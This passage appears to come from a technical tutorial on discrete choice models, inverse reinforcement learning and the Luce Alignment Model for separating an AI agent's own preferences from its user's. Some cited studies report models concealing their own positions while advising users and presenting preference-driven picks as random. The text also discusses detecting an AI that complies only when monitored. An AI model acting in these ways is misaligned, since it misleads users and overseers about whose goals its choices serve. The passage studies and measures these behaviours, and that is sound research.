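When one action affects which choices come later, behaviour also depends on how the agent plans. Economists study such behaviour with *dynamic discrete choice* models. John Rust extended the logit to these models in 1987, in a study of when to replace bus engines. In situation $s$, action $a$ brings an immediate payoff $r(s,a)$ and leads to situation $s'$ with probability $T(s'|s,a)$. The agent multiplies the value of the next step by a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With standard Gumbel noise, it chooses by a logit with utilities

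$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \delta\sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,W(s'), \qquad W(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

The choices reveal differences in $Q$, which combine immediate payoffs with expectations about the future. Suppose a coding agent tests its code before moving to the next step 69% of the time, so $Q$ is 0.8 units higher for testing than for skipping the test. Skipping has an immediate payoff of zero, and starting the next step with tested code is worth 2 units more at that step than starting it with untested code.

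| Discount factor | Discounted benefit of testing | Immediate payoff of testing | Testing rate if the later benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.8 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | −1.0 | 27% |

All three agents behave identically now. The first likes testing for its own sake, while the last dislikes it but plans ahead. They would act differently if, for example, another program took over the testing.

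Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that to identify an agent's payoffs, an analyst must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the noise, and the agent's current and future payoffs from one reference action. Exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions then fits the data. If the analyst changes any of the three, a different set fits equally well. The result assumes that the agent's beliefs about what each action leads to are correct, so it does not address the problem in the diagnosis study.

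Even without a reference payoff, an analyst who fixes the discount factor and noise can identify differences between certain plans from the data. In the coding example, the analyst could compare skipping tests now and next time with testing now and skipping next time, assuming the agent chooses optimally afterwards.

Researchers often fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, instead study how to identify it from changes that affect future payoffs but not current ones. If the later benefit of testing rose from 2 to 3 units and the testing rate rose from 69% to 85%, testing's lead in value over not testing would have grown by 0.9. Since the benefit rose by one unit, the discount factor would be 0.9. Over longer horizons, the value of the future also depends on the discount factor,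 and Abbring and Daljord show that several discount factors can then fit the same choices. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) narrows the possible values by restricting the shape of the payoff function.

### Is the reference payoff a harmless assumption?

In a one-off choice, the analyst can safely set one option's utility to zero because only differences in utility affect the choice. When choices come in a sequence, the analyst has to fix one payoff in every situation. For example, an agent that faces ten situations with three actions each has 30 payoffs but only 20 free choice probabilities, so ten payoffs must be set using something other than the observed choices.

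*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls this "a *normalization*, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The first description is right about fitting the observed behaviour, and the second is right about predicting behaviour in a new environment. For any function $h$ of the situation, the payoffs

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \delta\sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

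produce the same behaviour as $r$. In the coding example with $\delta$ = 0.9, let $h$ be 1 for tested code and 0 for untested code. The new payoffs add a bonus of 0.9 for each test and a charge of 1 for each step that starts with tested code. The charge comes one step later, so its present value is also 0.9 and the two cancel. Now suppose that the testing tool starts to crash half the time, leaving the code untested. The bonus is still 0.9, but the expected charge falls to 0.45. An analyst who had recovered $r'$ instead of $r$ would predict too much testing.

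Some questions can be answered without knowing the payoffs. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that if a quantity is the same under all payoffs consistent with the choice probabilities, the data identify it without a reference payoff.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists reached much the same model through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour so that an AI can learn from it. Rawat and Rust show that a common version, in which the agent gets a bonus for varying its actions, gives the same choice probabilities as Rust's model. But economists assume that the agent's choices vary because it sees payoffs the analyst doesn't, rather than because it values variety.

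The method can be useful without identifying anyone's values. Google researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, weighing traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16% to 24%. They did not need to find a unique reward function, because more than one can produce good recommendations on the same roads.

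Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching the same agent in two sufficiently different environments identifies the reward up to a constant. In the coding example, the crashing tool would provide a second environment. The result assumes that the agent plans well in both environments and that its discount factor is known.

### Rewards and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent plans well. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, so every reward is compatible with every behaviour. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since the planner's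 mistakes can differ between environments.

We would normally reject such explanations as contrived and choose the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't solve the problem, because several absurd explanations are very short once the behaviour itself has been described:

- The agent wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The agent is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what it does.
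- The agent wants the opposite of what it does, and always picks the worst action by its own standards.

A sensible explanation of people's choices needs more detail. In experiments, for example, people offer more for goods after thinking about a large, irrelevant number. An account of their values has to classify this effect as a bias and state its strength, but classify paying more for better chocolate as a preference. The account has to add these labels because the behaviour doesn't contain them.

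Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation of an agent's behavior also gives an explanation that fits the same behavior and has nearly the same length. For example, a model that diagnoses patients well could be trying to harm them and failing every time. The logit excludes this by assuming that agents more often choose the options they value more. Reward learning needs the same kind of assumption to tell reliable labelers from adversaries. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they can't be inferred from observation alone.

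Critics reply that the argument proves too much. One could also split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in absurd ways, such as a single law that lists every event, yet physicists still find useful laws. They add that a sensible account of human values may be complicated and still be part of the shortest description of human behaviour, if something like it produces that behaviour. This second point is a fair objection to the claim that sensible explanations are longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments and label a conjecture. It doesn't answer the reversal argument, which doesn't depend on that claim. An absurd split also matters little to someone who only wants to predict events, whereas a developer who trains an AI on the recovered reward needs to separate the reward from the human's planning correctly, because the AI will pursue that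 reward without the human's mistakes.

A developer can exclude the worst explanations of people's choices with a few assumptions, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This assumption rules out the explanation that people always choose the opposite of what they want, but it leaves many others that differ over which choices are mistakes.

### How much small errors matter

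*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) later characterised the set of rewards that fit unlimited data under specific assumptions about planning. It covers several data sources, including demonstrations and comparisons between sequences of actions. A developer can use these results to check whether the remaining ambiguity matters for the intended use.

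Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that if the agent chooses by a softmax, the recovered reward has little ambiguity as long as the environment stays the same. But none of the three standard planning models guarantees that the recovered reward will lead to good behaviour in a new environment. They also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed outcomes of actions, can produce a reward nearly unrelated to the true one.

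A larger version of the testing example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 900 for each test and a penalty of 1,000 for each step that starts with tested code. At its true discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel, so much smaller rewards and penalties decide whether it tests. An analyst who knows the penalty but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 would infer a bonus of about 910. An AI trained on the inferred reward with a discount factor of 0.9 would gain about 10 units from every test, so it would test constantly.

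The theorems describe worst cases, and this example needs large payoffs that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting which rewards count as plausible may reduce the problem. An analyst can also repeat the estimate over a range of discount factors. In the original testing example, any discount factor from 0.8 to 0.95 gives an immediate payoff between −0.8 and −1.1, so the conclusion that the agent dislikes testing holds across that range.

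## Telling an AI's own preferences from those of the person it serves

When an AI agent books a flight for someone, its choices may mix that person's preferences with its own. A single set of weights fitted to those choices would then describe neither the person's preferences nor the AI's. Suleymanov (2026) proposes a model of this mixture in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* and works out when researchers can use choices to separate the two sets of preferences.

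### The Luce Alignment Model

In the *Luce Alignment Model*, the agent follows the person's logit with probability $\alpha$ and its own logit otherwise. It picks option $x$ from menu $S$ with probability

$$p(x,S) = \alpha\,\frac{u(x)}{\sum_{k\in S}u(k)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{v(x)}{\sum_{k\in S}v(k)}.$$

Here $u$ contains the person's utilities and $v$ the AI's. These utilities are positive and correspond to $e^V$ in the earlier notation, so utilities of 8 and 1 are about 2.1 units of $V$ apart. *Compliance* is the value of $\alpha$, and *alignment* is how similar $u$ and $v$ are.

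Suppose $x$ is a cheap flight with a stopover, and $y$ and $z$ are direct flights on two airlines. The person's utilities are 8, 1 and 1, the AI's are 1, 8 and 9, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

| Menu | Person's choices | AI's own choices | Choices the agent makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$, $y$ | 89%, 11% | 11%, 89% | 50%, 50% |
| $x$, $z$ | 89%, 11% | 10%, 90% | 49%, 51% |
| $y$, $z$ | 50%, 50% | 47%, 53% | 49%, 51% |
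| $x$, $y$, $z$ | 80%, 10%, 10% | 6%, 44%, 50% | 43%, 27%, 30% |

The agent looks almost indifferent in every pair because the two sets of preferences nearly cancel. But adding flight $z$ to the pair of $x$ and $y$ raises the odds of $x$ to $y$ from 1 to about 1.57. The AI's own preferences lead to $z$ half the time, and the person's only a tenth of the time. The person prefers $x$, and their preferences now produce 64% of the choices of $x$ or $y$, up from 50%.

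### Why alignment and compliance can look the same

An agent that shares the person's preferences chooses exactly as the person would, whatever its $\alpha$. So does an agent with completely different preferences and an $\alpha$ of 1. We can't tell them apart by their choices from any menu, but they may behave differently after an update. If $\alpha$ fell to 0.8, the aligned agent would still pick the cheap flight from the triple 80% of the time, while an agent with utilities of 1, 8 and 9 would pick it 65% of the time.

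Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, found a model that resembles the second agent. They had six language models pick sides on contested questions, then asked them for advice on behalf of users who leaned one way or the other. On public policy, Ministral 14B's advice followed the user's lean almost perfectly. But a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations was 88% accurate at identifying the side Ministral itself had picked, against a baseline of 53%. The model still represented its own position internally, although its advice gave little sign of it.

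### When the person's choices are observed

Suleymanov proves that the agent's choices satisfy IIA only if $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, or if $u$ and $v$ are proportional. Under the model, a change in odds between menus therefore reveals both a second set of preferences and partial compliance. If the analyst also knows the person's choice probabilities $h$, two menus $S$ and $T$ are enough to calculate $\alpha$:

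$$\Delta = p(x,S)\,p(y,T) - p(y,S)\,p(x,T),$$
$$\Phi = p(x,S)\,h(y,T) + h(x,S)\,p(y,T) - p(x,T)\,h(y,S) - h(x,T)\,p(y,S),$$
$$\alpha = \Delta/\Phi.$$

$\Delta$ measures how much the agent's odds change between the menus, and $\Phi$ compares the agent's odds with the person's in the same way. Each logit satisfies IIA, so the terms that involve only one of them cancel and only the terms that combine the two remain. This gives $\Delta = \alpha(1-\alpha)C$ and $\Phi = (1-\alpha)C$, with the same $C$, so $\Delta/\Phi = \alpha$.

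For the flights, with the triple as $S$ and the pair of $x$ and $y$ as $T$, $\Delta$ is 0.078 and $\Phi$ is 0.156, so $\Delta/\Phi$ is 0.5. The analyst can then subtract the person's part to find the AI's own probability of picking $x$ from the triple, which is (0.428 − 0.5 × 0.8)/0.5, or 0.056. Repeating the calculation for $y$ and $z$ shows that the AI's own utilities for $x$, $y$ and $z$ are in the ratio 1 : 8 : 9.

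Adding an option $z$ to a menu is informative only if it changes the odds of choosing $x$ over $y$. For that to happen, the person and the AI must have different odds of choosing $x$ over $y$, and $z$ must take a different share of each one's choices. In one of Suleymanov's examples, the person and the AI rank three options in opposite orders, but the middle option takes a third of the choices from both, so adding it doesn't change the odds between the other two. An analyst should therefore use several menus. This also provides a check, because every informative comparison must give the same $\alpha$.

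The method needs a lot of data. Distinguishing odds of 1.57 from odds of 1 by two standard errors takes about 200 choices from each of the two menus. Estimating $\alpha$ with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 1,160 choices from each, even if the person's probabilities are known exactly.

### When only the agent's choices are observed

A company that sees only the agent's choices cannot tell which utilities belong to the person, because swapping $u$ with $v$ and $\alpha$ with $1-\alpha$ leaves every choice probability unchanged. Suleymanov shows that if there are at least four options and the choice probabilities violate IIA, the two sets of utilities are identified apart from this swap, except at a negligible set of parameter values (they are *generically* identified).

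The proof starts with a guess $\kappa$ at the ratio $u(y)/u(x)$ and calculates $\kappa\,p(x,S) - p(y,S)$ for each menu that contains $x$ and $y$. If the guess is right, the person's part cancels, and the remainder is inversely proportional to the AI's total utility for the menu. With a fourth option $t$, these totals satisfy

$$v(\{x,y,z,t\}) + v(\{x,y\}) = v(\{x,y,z\}) + v(\{x,y,t\}).$$

The reciprocals of the four remainders must add up in the same way, which gives a cubic equation in $\kappa$. The person's ratio and the AI's ratio both solve it, usually along with a third, spurious root. In an example with a true $\alpha$ of 0.75, the roots for one option are 2, 0.8 and 1.34. The pair 2 and 0.8 implies an $\alpha$ of 0.75 or 0.25, and the pair 2 and 1.34 implies 0.41 or 0.59. Only 0.75 or 0.25 also fits the other options.

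This argument needs no measured attributes, unlike the identification results for continuous distributions of weights. Computer scientists have studied the same mixture of two logits. According to *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022), choices from menus of three generically identify the mixture when there are four options, and choices from pairs do so when there are five. One exception to the result for pairs occurs when the AI's preferences exactly reverse the person's and $\alpha$ is 0.5, as in the earlier case of a population split evenly between opposite weights. The flight example is close to this exception.

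Suleymanov suggests comparing $\alpha$ in monitored tests with $\alpha$ in ordinary use to detect an AI that complies only while someone is watching. The label swap limits this comparison. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 in the test but could be either 0.7 or 0.3 in use, we can't tell whether compliance rose or fell.

### Other reasons for odds to change

The identification argument attributes every violation of IIA to a second set of preferences. But the language models that Buchanan and Foster tested also violated IIA when they chose investments without serving a particular person.

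Option order alone can make an AI appear to have preferences of its own. Suppose a fully compliant agent serves someone who gives $x$ twice the utility of $y$ or $z$, but whichever option comes first gets ten times its usual utility. If the analyst randomises the order and pools the answers, the odds of $x$ to $y$ are 1.27 when only those two are offered and 1.36 when $z$ is added. The odds change because pooling different orders creates a mixture of logits, as a second set of preferences would.

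Position effects of this size are realistic. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had AI agents shop from a grid of eight products in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). Their estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would choose a product in the top left corner over an identical one in the bottom right at odds of nearly 9 to 1. Telling agents to ignore position did not significantly reduce such effects. A better control is to keep $x$ and $y$ in the same positions, add $z$ at the end, and compare the odds of $x$ over $y$ separately for each order of $x$ and $y$. A single logit with fixed position effects then gives the same odds with and without $z$.

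Adding an option that is almost never chosen can also change the odds between the other options. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested a commercial classifier that assigns texts to categories and so has no person's preferences to follow. They averaged over option orders and repeated the calls to measure random variation. Adding an unrelated category that received at most 0.1% of the probability still typically moved the log odds between the right answer and its main rival by about 0.2. With a fixed $\alpha$, an option with such a small share could move them by only about 0.02, provided that both answers have at least 5% of the probability. Two sets of preferences therefore can't explain the result. Adding an obviously bad flight would test a booking agent in the same way.

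Decoys are harder to rule out. A *decoy* is an option that is worse than $x$ in every respect but at least as good as $y$ in some respect, and adding one can make people switch from $y$ to $x$. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes a test of this effect on language models. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that a single chooser that ranks options on two attributes can reverse its choice in this way, because the decoy changes the ranks of both original options. Suleymanov's model can also produce a reversal, so a reversal alone doesn't rule it out. But in any mixture of logits with a fixed $\alpha$, adding an option never raises the probability of an existing one. If the agent chose $x$ more than 50% of the time after $z$ was added to the menu, the model would be wrong.

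The agent may also misread the menu. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an AI that has one fixed ranking but may overlook some options or consider others that aren't on offer. The paper shows that, under a consistency condition on how the AI reads menus, its responses to one-option menus reveal how it reads all the larger ones. Offering each flight alone is therefore an easy control.

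### When compliance depends on the menu

The formula for $\alpha$ assumes that the agent is equally compliant in every menu. But an agent might defer to the person about ordinary flights and follow its own preferences more often when one airline looks unsafe. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the pairs and 0.4 in the triple. Comparing the triple with the pair of $x$ and $y$ then gives an estimate of 0.20, and comparing it with the pair of $x$ and $z$ gives 0.11. Both estimates are below both true values. The disagreement between the estimates shows that the model is wrong, but detecting that disagreement would take thousands of choices.

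Pradhan and colleagues' results suggest that compliance varies with the task. All six models argued for either side at nearly full strength when asked to make the case for it. When users asked for advice on their own decisions, the models gave less weight to the side the user leaned toward. The models also pushed their own views most on moral questions and least on public policy. An $\alpha$ estimated from one kind of task may therefore not apply to another.

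### When the odds don't change

If an AI's choices satisfy IIA but differ from the person's, the model implies that $\alpha$ is zero, meaning that the AI ignores the person. This conclusion is wrong for two kinds of agent.

One agent has the person's preferences but chooses with less noise. With utilities of 64, 1 and 1, it picks the cheap flight from the three options 97% of the time, compared with the person's 80%. Under Suleymanov's definition, the agent is misaligned because its utilities are not proportional to the person's 8, 1 and 1. But the logarithms are proportional, so the agent has the same exchange rates at twice the scale. Comparing logarithms, as in a Swait-Louviere test, avoids this mistake.

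The other kind of agent blends both sets of preferences in every choice instead of switching between them. If it averages the person's $V$ and its own, its utilities for the flights are about 2.8, 2.8 and 3. The odds of $x$ to $y$ are then 1 in every menu, so fitting the model would show no compliance, even though the agent gives the person's preferences half the weight.

### Serving different people

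Many of these problems become easier if the analyst changes the person as well as the menu. Suppose the agent now serves someone who prefers $y$ to $x$ by 8 to 1. When only $x$ and $y are offered, the person's share for $x$ falls from 89% to 11%, and the agent's share falls from 50% to 11%. The agent's share fell by half as much, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. This comparison works even if IIA holds, and it takes about 230 choices per person to estimate $\alpha$ with a standard error of 0.05. The analyst can also tell the person's preferences from the AI's, because only the person's change. The comparison assumes that $\alpha$ and the AI's own preferences stay the same for both people.

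Choices made for a third person, who is indifferent between $x$ and $y$, help distinguish switching from blending. Under both accounts, the agent picks $x$ 50% of the time for the first person and 11% for the second. For the third, it picks $x$ 31% of the time under switching and 26% under blending. Detecting this difference takes about 400 choices.

The analyst can also ask the AI to choose when it isn't serving anyone. *AI Revealed Preferences* found that models have many preferences that their training objectives don't easily explain. If the AI's preferences stay the same when it serves someone, the choices it makes on its own provide a direct estimate of $v$.

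Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Value Leakage*. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, and separately asked them to pick at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they preferred, usually while presenting the choice as random. This is good evidence that models' own preferences affect the choices they make for users, but it is not enough to determine $\alpha$. A model that picks its preferred activity 60% of the time might follow the user's request 80% of the time and otherwise always pick the activity it prefers, or it might follow the request half the time and otherwise pick the activity it prefers 70% of the time.

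### The search for an application

Nobody appears to have fitted the Luce Alignment Model to real choices yet. Suleymanov's paper contains only constructed examples, and two later experiments that cite it were designed to answer other questions.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) recorded 267 people's choices between lotteries and Claude Opus 4.5's predictions when acting for them. Claude matched 74% of people's new choices when it saw their earlier ones, and 71% when it saw instructions they had written. Every menu had only two options, so the data can't show a change in odds between menus. Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as past choices, which suggests that many people had trouble describing their own preferences. When an agent faithfully follows a poor description, the resulting disagreement with the person will look as if it came from the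 agent's own preferences.

Giving the agent explicit weights for an invented person avoids this problem. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) did this with four-option menus in random order. GPT-5.4 Mini picked the best option for that person 73% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Nano did so 56% of the time. In a separate prompt without the menu, both models always named the attribute with the largest weight, so they could read the weights. Their mistakes on the menus could come from noise or from their own preferences, and Gupta did not vary the menus in a way that would separate the two.

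*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested shopping agents on both pairs and trios of products, and some conditions stated a user's preferences. The trios were a small robustness check, with 800 trials per model spread over 20 trios, or 40 per trio. That is about a fifth of the number needed to detect the change in odds in the flight example.

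## Testing whether choices come from stable weights

A logit model returns weights for almost any agent, including one that follows a rigid rule or has no view on the question. Several tests can show whether it is reasonable to interpret an estimated weight as a value.

| Test | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Predict held-out choices, including new kinds of trade-off | The utility formula is wrong or leaves out something the agent responds to |
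| Repeat questions, both on the same day and weeks later | Noise, if answers vary equally at any interval; changing weights, if they drift apart over time |
| Reword the questions | The weights depend partly on the wording |
| Drop an option and re-estimate | The options share noise, people differ in their weights, or utilities depend on the menu |
| Simulate agents with known weights and refit | The comparisons or the software cannot recover weights even when they exist |
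| Compare with rules that are not weighted sums | The agent has a priority or a prohibition, not an exchange rate |

### A fixed priority that looks like an exchange rate

Suppose an agent always prefers the safer answer, however much less helpful it is, and uses helpfulness only to break ties on safety. Economists call this rule *lexicographic* because it ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. Suppose the agent also picks the wrong answer by mistake 10% of the time.

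An analyst who doesn't know the rule offers the agent two kinds of comparison. In the first, the answers are equally safe but differ by four points of helpfulness, and the agent picks the more helpful answer 90% of the time. The second is a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, and the agent picks the safer answer 90% of the time. The table gives the fitted weights for three possible trade-offs.

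| The safer answer is | Helpfulness weight | Safety weight | Helpfulness points per safety point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points safer, 1 less helpful | 0.55 | 0.92 | 1.7 |
| 3 points safer, 3 less helpful | 0.55 | 1.28 | 2.3 |
| 1 point safer, 6 less helpful | 0.55 | 5.49 | 10 |

The agent has no exchange rate, even though each fit is perfect and an estimate of 2.3 looks plausible. The analyst's choice of comparisons entirely determines the estimates. If the tied answers differ by $a$ points of helpfulness, and the trade-off offers $c$ points of safety for $b$ points of helpfulness, the estimated rate is always $(a+b)/c$.

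Testing the logit on a new trade-off would reveal the problem. The weights in the second row predict a 12% chance that the agent will pick an answer that is one point safer and six points less helpful, but the agent picks it 90% of the time. Holding out more comparisons of the same two kinds would not reveal the problem, because the logit predicts them perfectly.

The test must set a small difference in the priority attribute against large differences in the others. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) notes that such a rule's rigidity does no harm to someone who never faces marginal differences. For the same reason, menus without marginal differences cannot reveal the rule. No finite test can prove that a priority is absolute. If the agent still chooses safety when doing so lowers helpfulness by 20 points, the analyst has shown only that any exchange rate is above 20.

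A prohibition such as "never allow X" works differently, because the agent can trade freely among the options that satisfy it. *Logic-Logit* (Zhang, Ren and Li, 2025) builds utilities from conditions of this kind. In its example, some families want a house that costs less than $500,000 and is close to either a good school or work. Each combination of conditions becomes a yes-or-no attribute with its own weight in a logit, so an analyst can compare this model with a plain weighted sum on held-out choices. Finding the right combinations is hard, since ten conditions allow 1,023 of them. If the agent never breaks the prohibition, the prohibition's weight has no finite estimate, for the reason given earlier for agents without noise.

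### Good predictions without meaningful weights

In *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, Cao, Nock and Davis (2026) simulated agents that followed five known rules, including a weighted sum with noise and a lexicographic rule that ignored very small differences. They fitted a logit and three more flexible models to 300 choices and tested them on 1,500 others. No model was best for every rule. The lowest average error score was 390 for the lexicographic agents and 691 for the weighted-sum agents. The lexicographic agents were easier to predict because their choices contained little randomness, so accurate predictions are not evidence that an agent uses a weighted sum.

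They also fitted the models to 822 real people, who each made 16 choices between energy policies with four attributes. When fitted to ten of a person's choices, the logit usually predicted five or six of the other six correctly. Yet 78% of the individual logits predicted at least one probability of exactly 0 or 1, a sign of separation. For many of these people, the model could predict the next choice even though their weights had no finite estimate.

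Simulation can show in advance whether a study can measure weights. The analyst picks plausible weights, generates choices on the planned menus, fits the model, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The estimates should centre on the true weights, and about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain them. Buchanan and Foster ran this type of check on a real language model when they recovered installed risk weights. Passing the check shows only that the method works when the agent has weights, so the analyst should also simulate agents that don't, such as the lexicographic one above, and confirm that the planned tests would detect them.

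### The Hausman-McFadden test

In 1984, Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published a formal test of IIA. The analyst needs choices from menus of at least three options and fits the logit twice. The full fit uses everything. The restricted fit removes one option, say C, from every menu, along with every choice of C. Under IIA, people who didn't pick C choose between A and B by the same logit as if C had never been there, so both fits estimate the same weights. The test statistic is

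$$H = (\hat\beta_R - \hat\beta_F)^{\top}\,[V_R - V_F]^{-1}\,(\hat\beta_R - \hat\beta_F),$$

where $\hat\beta_R$ and $\hat\beta_F$ are the restricted and full estimates and $V_R$ and $V_F$ are their covariance matrices. The variances are subtracted because the full fit is the more precise one, and under IIA its error is uncorrelated with the gap between the two estimates.

Suppose the model has a single weight, on safety, estimated at 0.80 (standard error 0.05) in the full fit and 0.95 (standard error 0.08) in the restricted fit. Then $H = 0.15^2/(0.08^2 - 0.05^2) = 5.8$, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one weight, so the test rejects IIA. In small samples, the estimated difference between the covariance matrices may not be positive definite, which makes the statistic unreliable or even negative.

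Pooled choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) when people have different weights, even if each person follows a logit model exactly. Rejecting IIA in pooled data therefore does not show that any individual lacks stable weights, so the next step is to fit a mixed logit or test each person separately.

With language models, the test is further limited because it removes option C from the analysis but not from the prompt. To learn how choices change when C is absent, the analyst has to collect choices from menus with and without C, fit each set separately, and compare the estimates. Because the two samples are independent, the variance of the difference between the estimates is the sum of their variances, whereas the original test subtracts them. Comparing ratios of weights is safer than comparing the weights themselves, since a longer menu may also change their scale.

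### People who change their answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in attributes such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. There were up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons each over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and attributes in a different order. The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

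In the larger study, people almost never changed their answers to three easy comparisons. On three controversial ones, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time (the abstract gives a range of 10% to 18% across both studies). Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent. Boerstler and colleagues also cite research on sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, in which 8% to 20% of people reversed their judgement.

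Changes of this size are compatible with stable weights. When two options differ in utility by 1.8, a logit chooser departs from their usual answer 14% of the time. The logit also predicts that people will waver most when the options are close in utility. The study found this pattern on the controversial comparisons, where consistency had a correlation of 0.43 with the utility gap implied by each person's fitted weights. Unstable answers also took longer, so haste doesn't explain them.

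To look for changes in the weights, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session. In the larger study, logistic models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 83% of all possible comparisons. As a benchmark, they simulated someone who applied a fixed order of priorities, starting with waiting time, and the models from that person's sessions agreed 89% of the time. They took the gap as evidence that real people change how they decide. But the simulated person made no errors, and real people with constant weights and some noise would also score below 89%. A fairer benchmark would include as much noise as the repeated questions revealed. The 89% is also another warning about fixed priorities, because the logit gave fairly consistent results across sessions even though the simulated person had no exchange rates.

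Models fitted to different people agreed 78% of the time, only slightly less often than models fitted to different sessions from the same person. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, so they contained less sampling error than the single-session models, and the real difference in agreement is probably larger.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Depending on the comparison, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. These figures slightly understate the inconsistency, because a person's usual answer is whichever one they gave more often. Someone who answered six times by coin flip would match their usual answer about 66% of the time on average, not 50%.

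This study has better evidence of real change. Models fitted to the same person's different sessions agreed less as the time between sessions grew, whereas constant noise would lower agreement equally at any interval. The correlation was weak (−0.12), and the change seems concentrated in some people. For the 153 people who were unstable by both measures, predictions generally got worse the further a choice was from the training session. Personal models also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for these people than for the 147 most stable people, although noise alone could cause that difference.

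People in the stable group also changed, each relying more and more on the attribute they considered most important. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should prefer the early answers, or settling on a considered view, in which case the later ones are better. A developer can't tell which from the choices alone. Interviews can help. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered while explaining their reasoning.

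### Answers without a preference behind them

More radically, some labelers may have no preference to measure. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on six decades of survey research to argue that this is common. People answer questions even when they have no opinion (a *non-attitude*), and they form other preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

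The researchers looked for evidence in two datasets of scores from 0 to 100. PRISM contains scores for AI answers, and PluriHarms contains judgements of how harmful a prompt is. In 136 of the 683 PRISM cases they could check, the same labeler gave near-identical material scores at least 15 points apart. One labeler scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the material was identical and classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. These percentages apply only to answers already known to be inconsistent, and the classification rests largely on whether the content seemed to give anyone a reason to have a preference.

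PluriHarms provides a test of whether labelers' scores change when a prompt is reworded. When two prompts meant the same thing, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One labeler gave 100 to a request for ways to defeat a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different technical language.

Inconsistent labelers also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is a bias and not just noise. The scale may explain part of the difference in ratings, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these labelers would produce a better reward model.

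Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a random utility model suits some unstable answers. A labeler who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on that preference is defensible. They object that the model does not separate this case from non-attitudes, or from answers that depend on wording or order. With suitable data, the model can make much of this separation. People who answer at random have weights near zero on every attribute, and an analyst can add wording and position to the utility as attributes. The analyst can also use a Swait-Louviere test to compare two wordings in the same way as two groups. If rewording changes only the scale, the exchange rate between attributes stays the same.

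Consistency tests can't detect whether labelers understand the question differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can answer consistently. Their weights on a reviewer's helpfulness score will differ even if one values information and support just as much as the other does. Asking a few labelers to explain the term in their own words is an easy way to check for such differences.

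### From forced choices to open-ended behaviour

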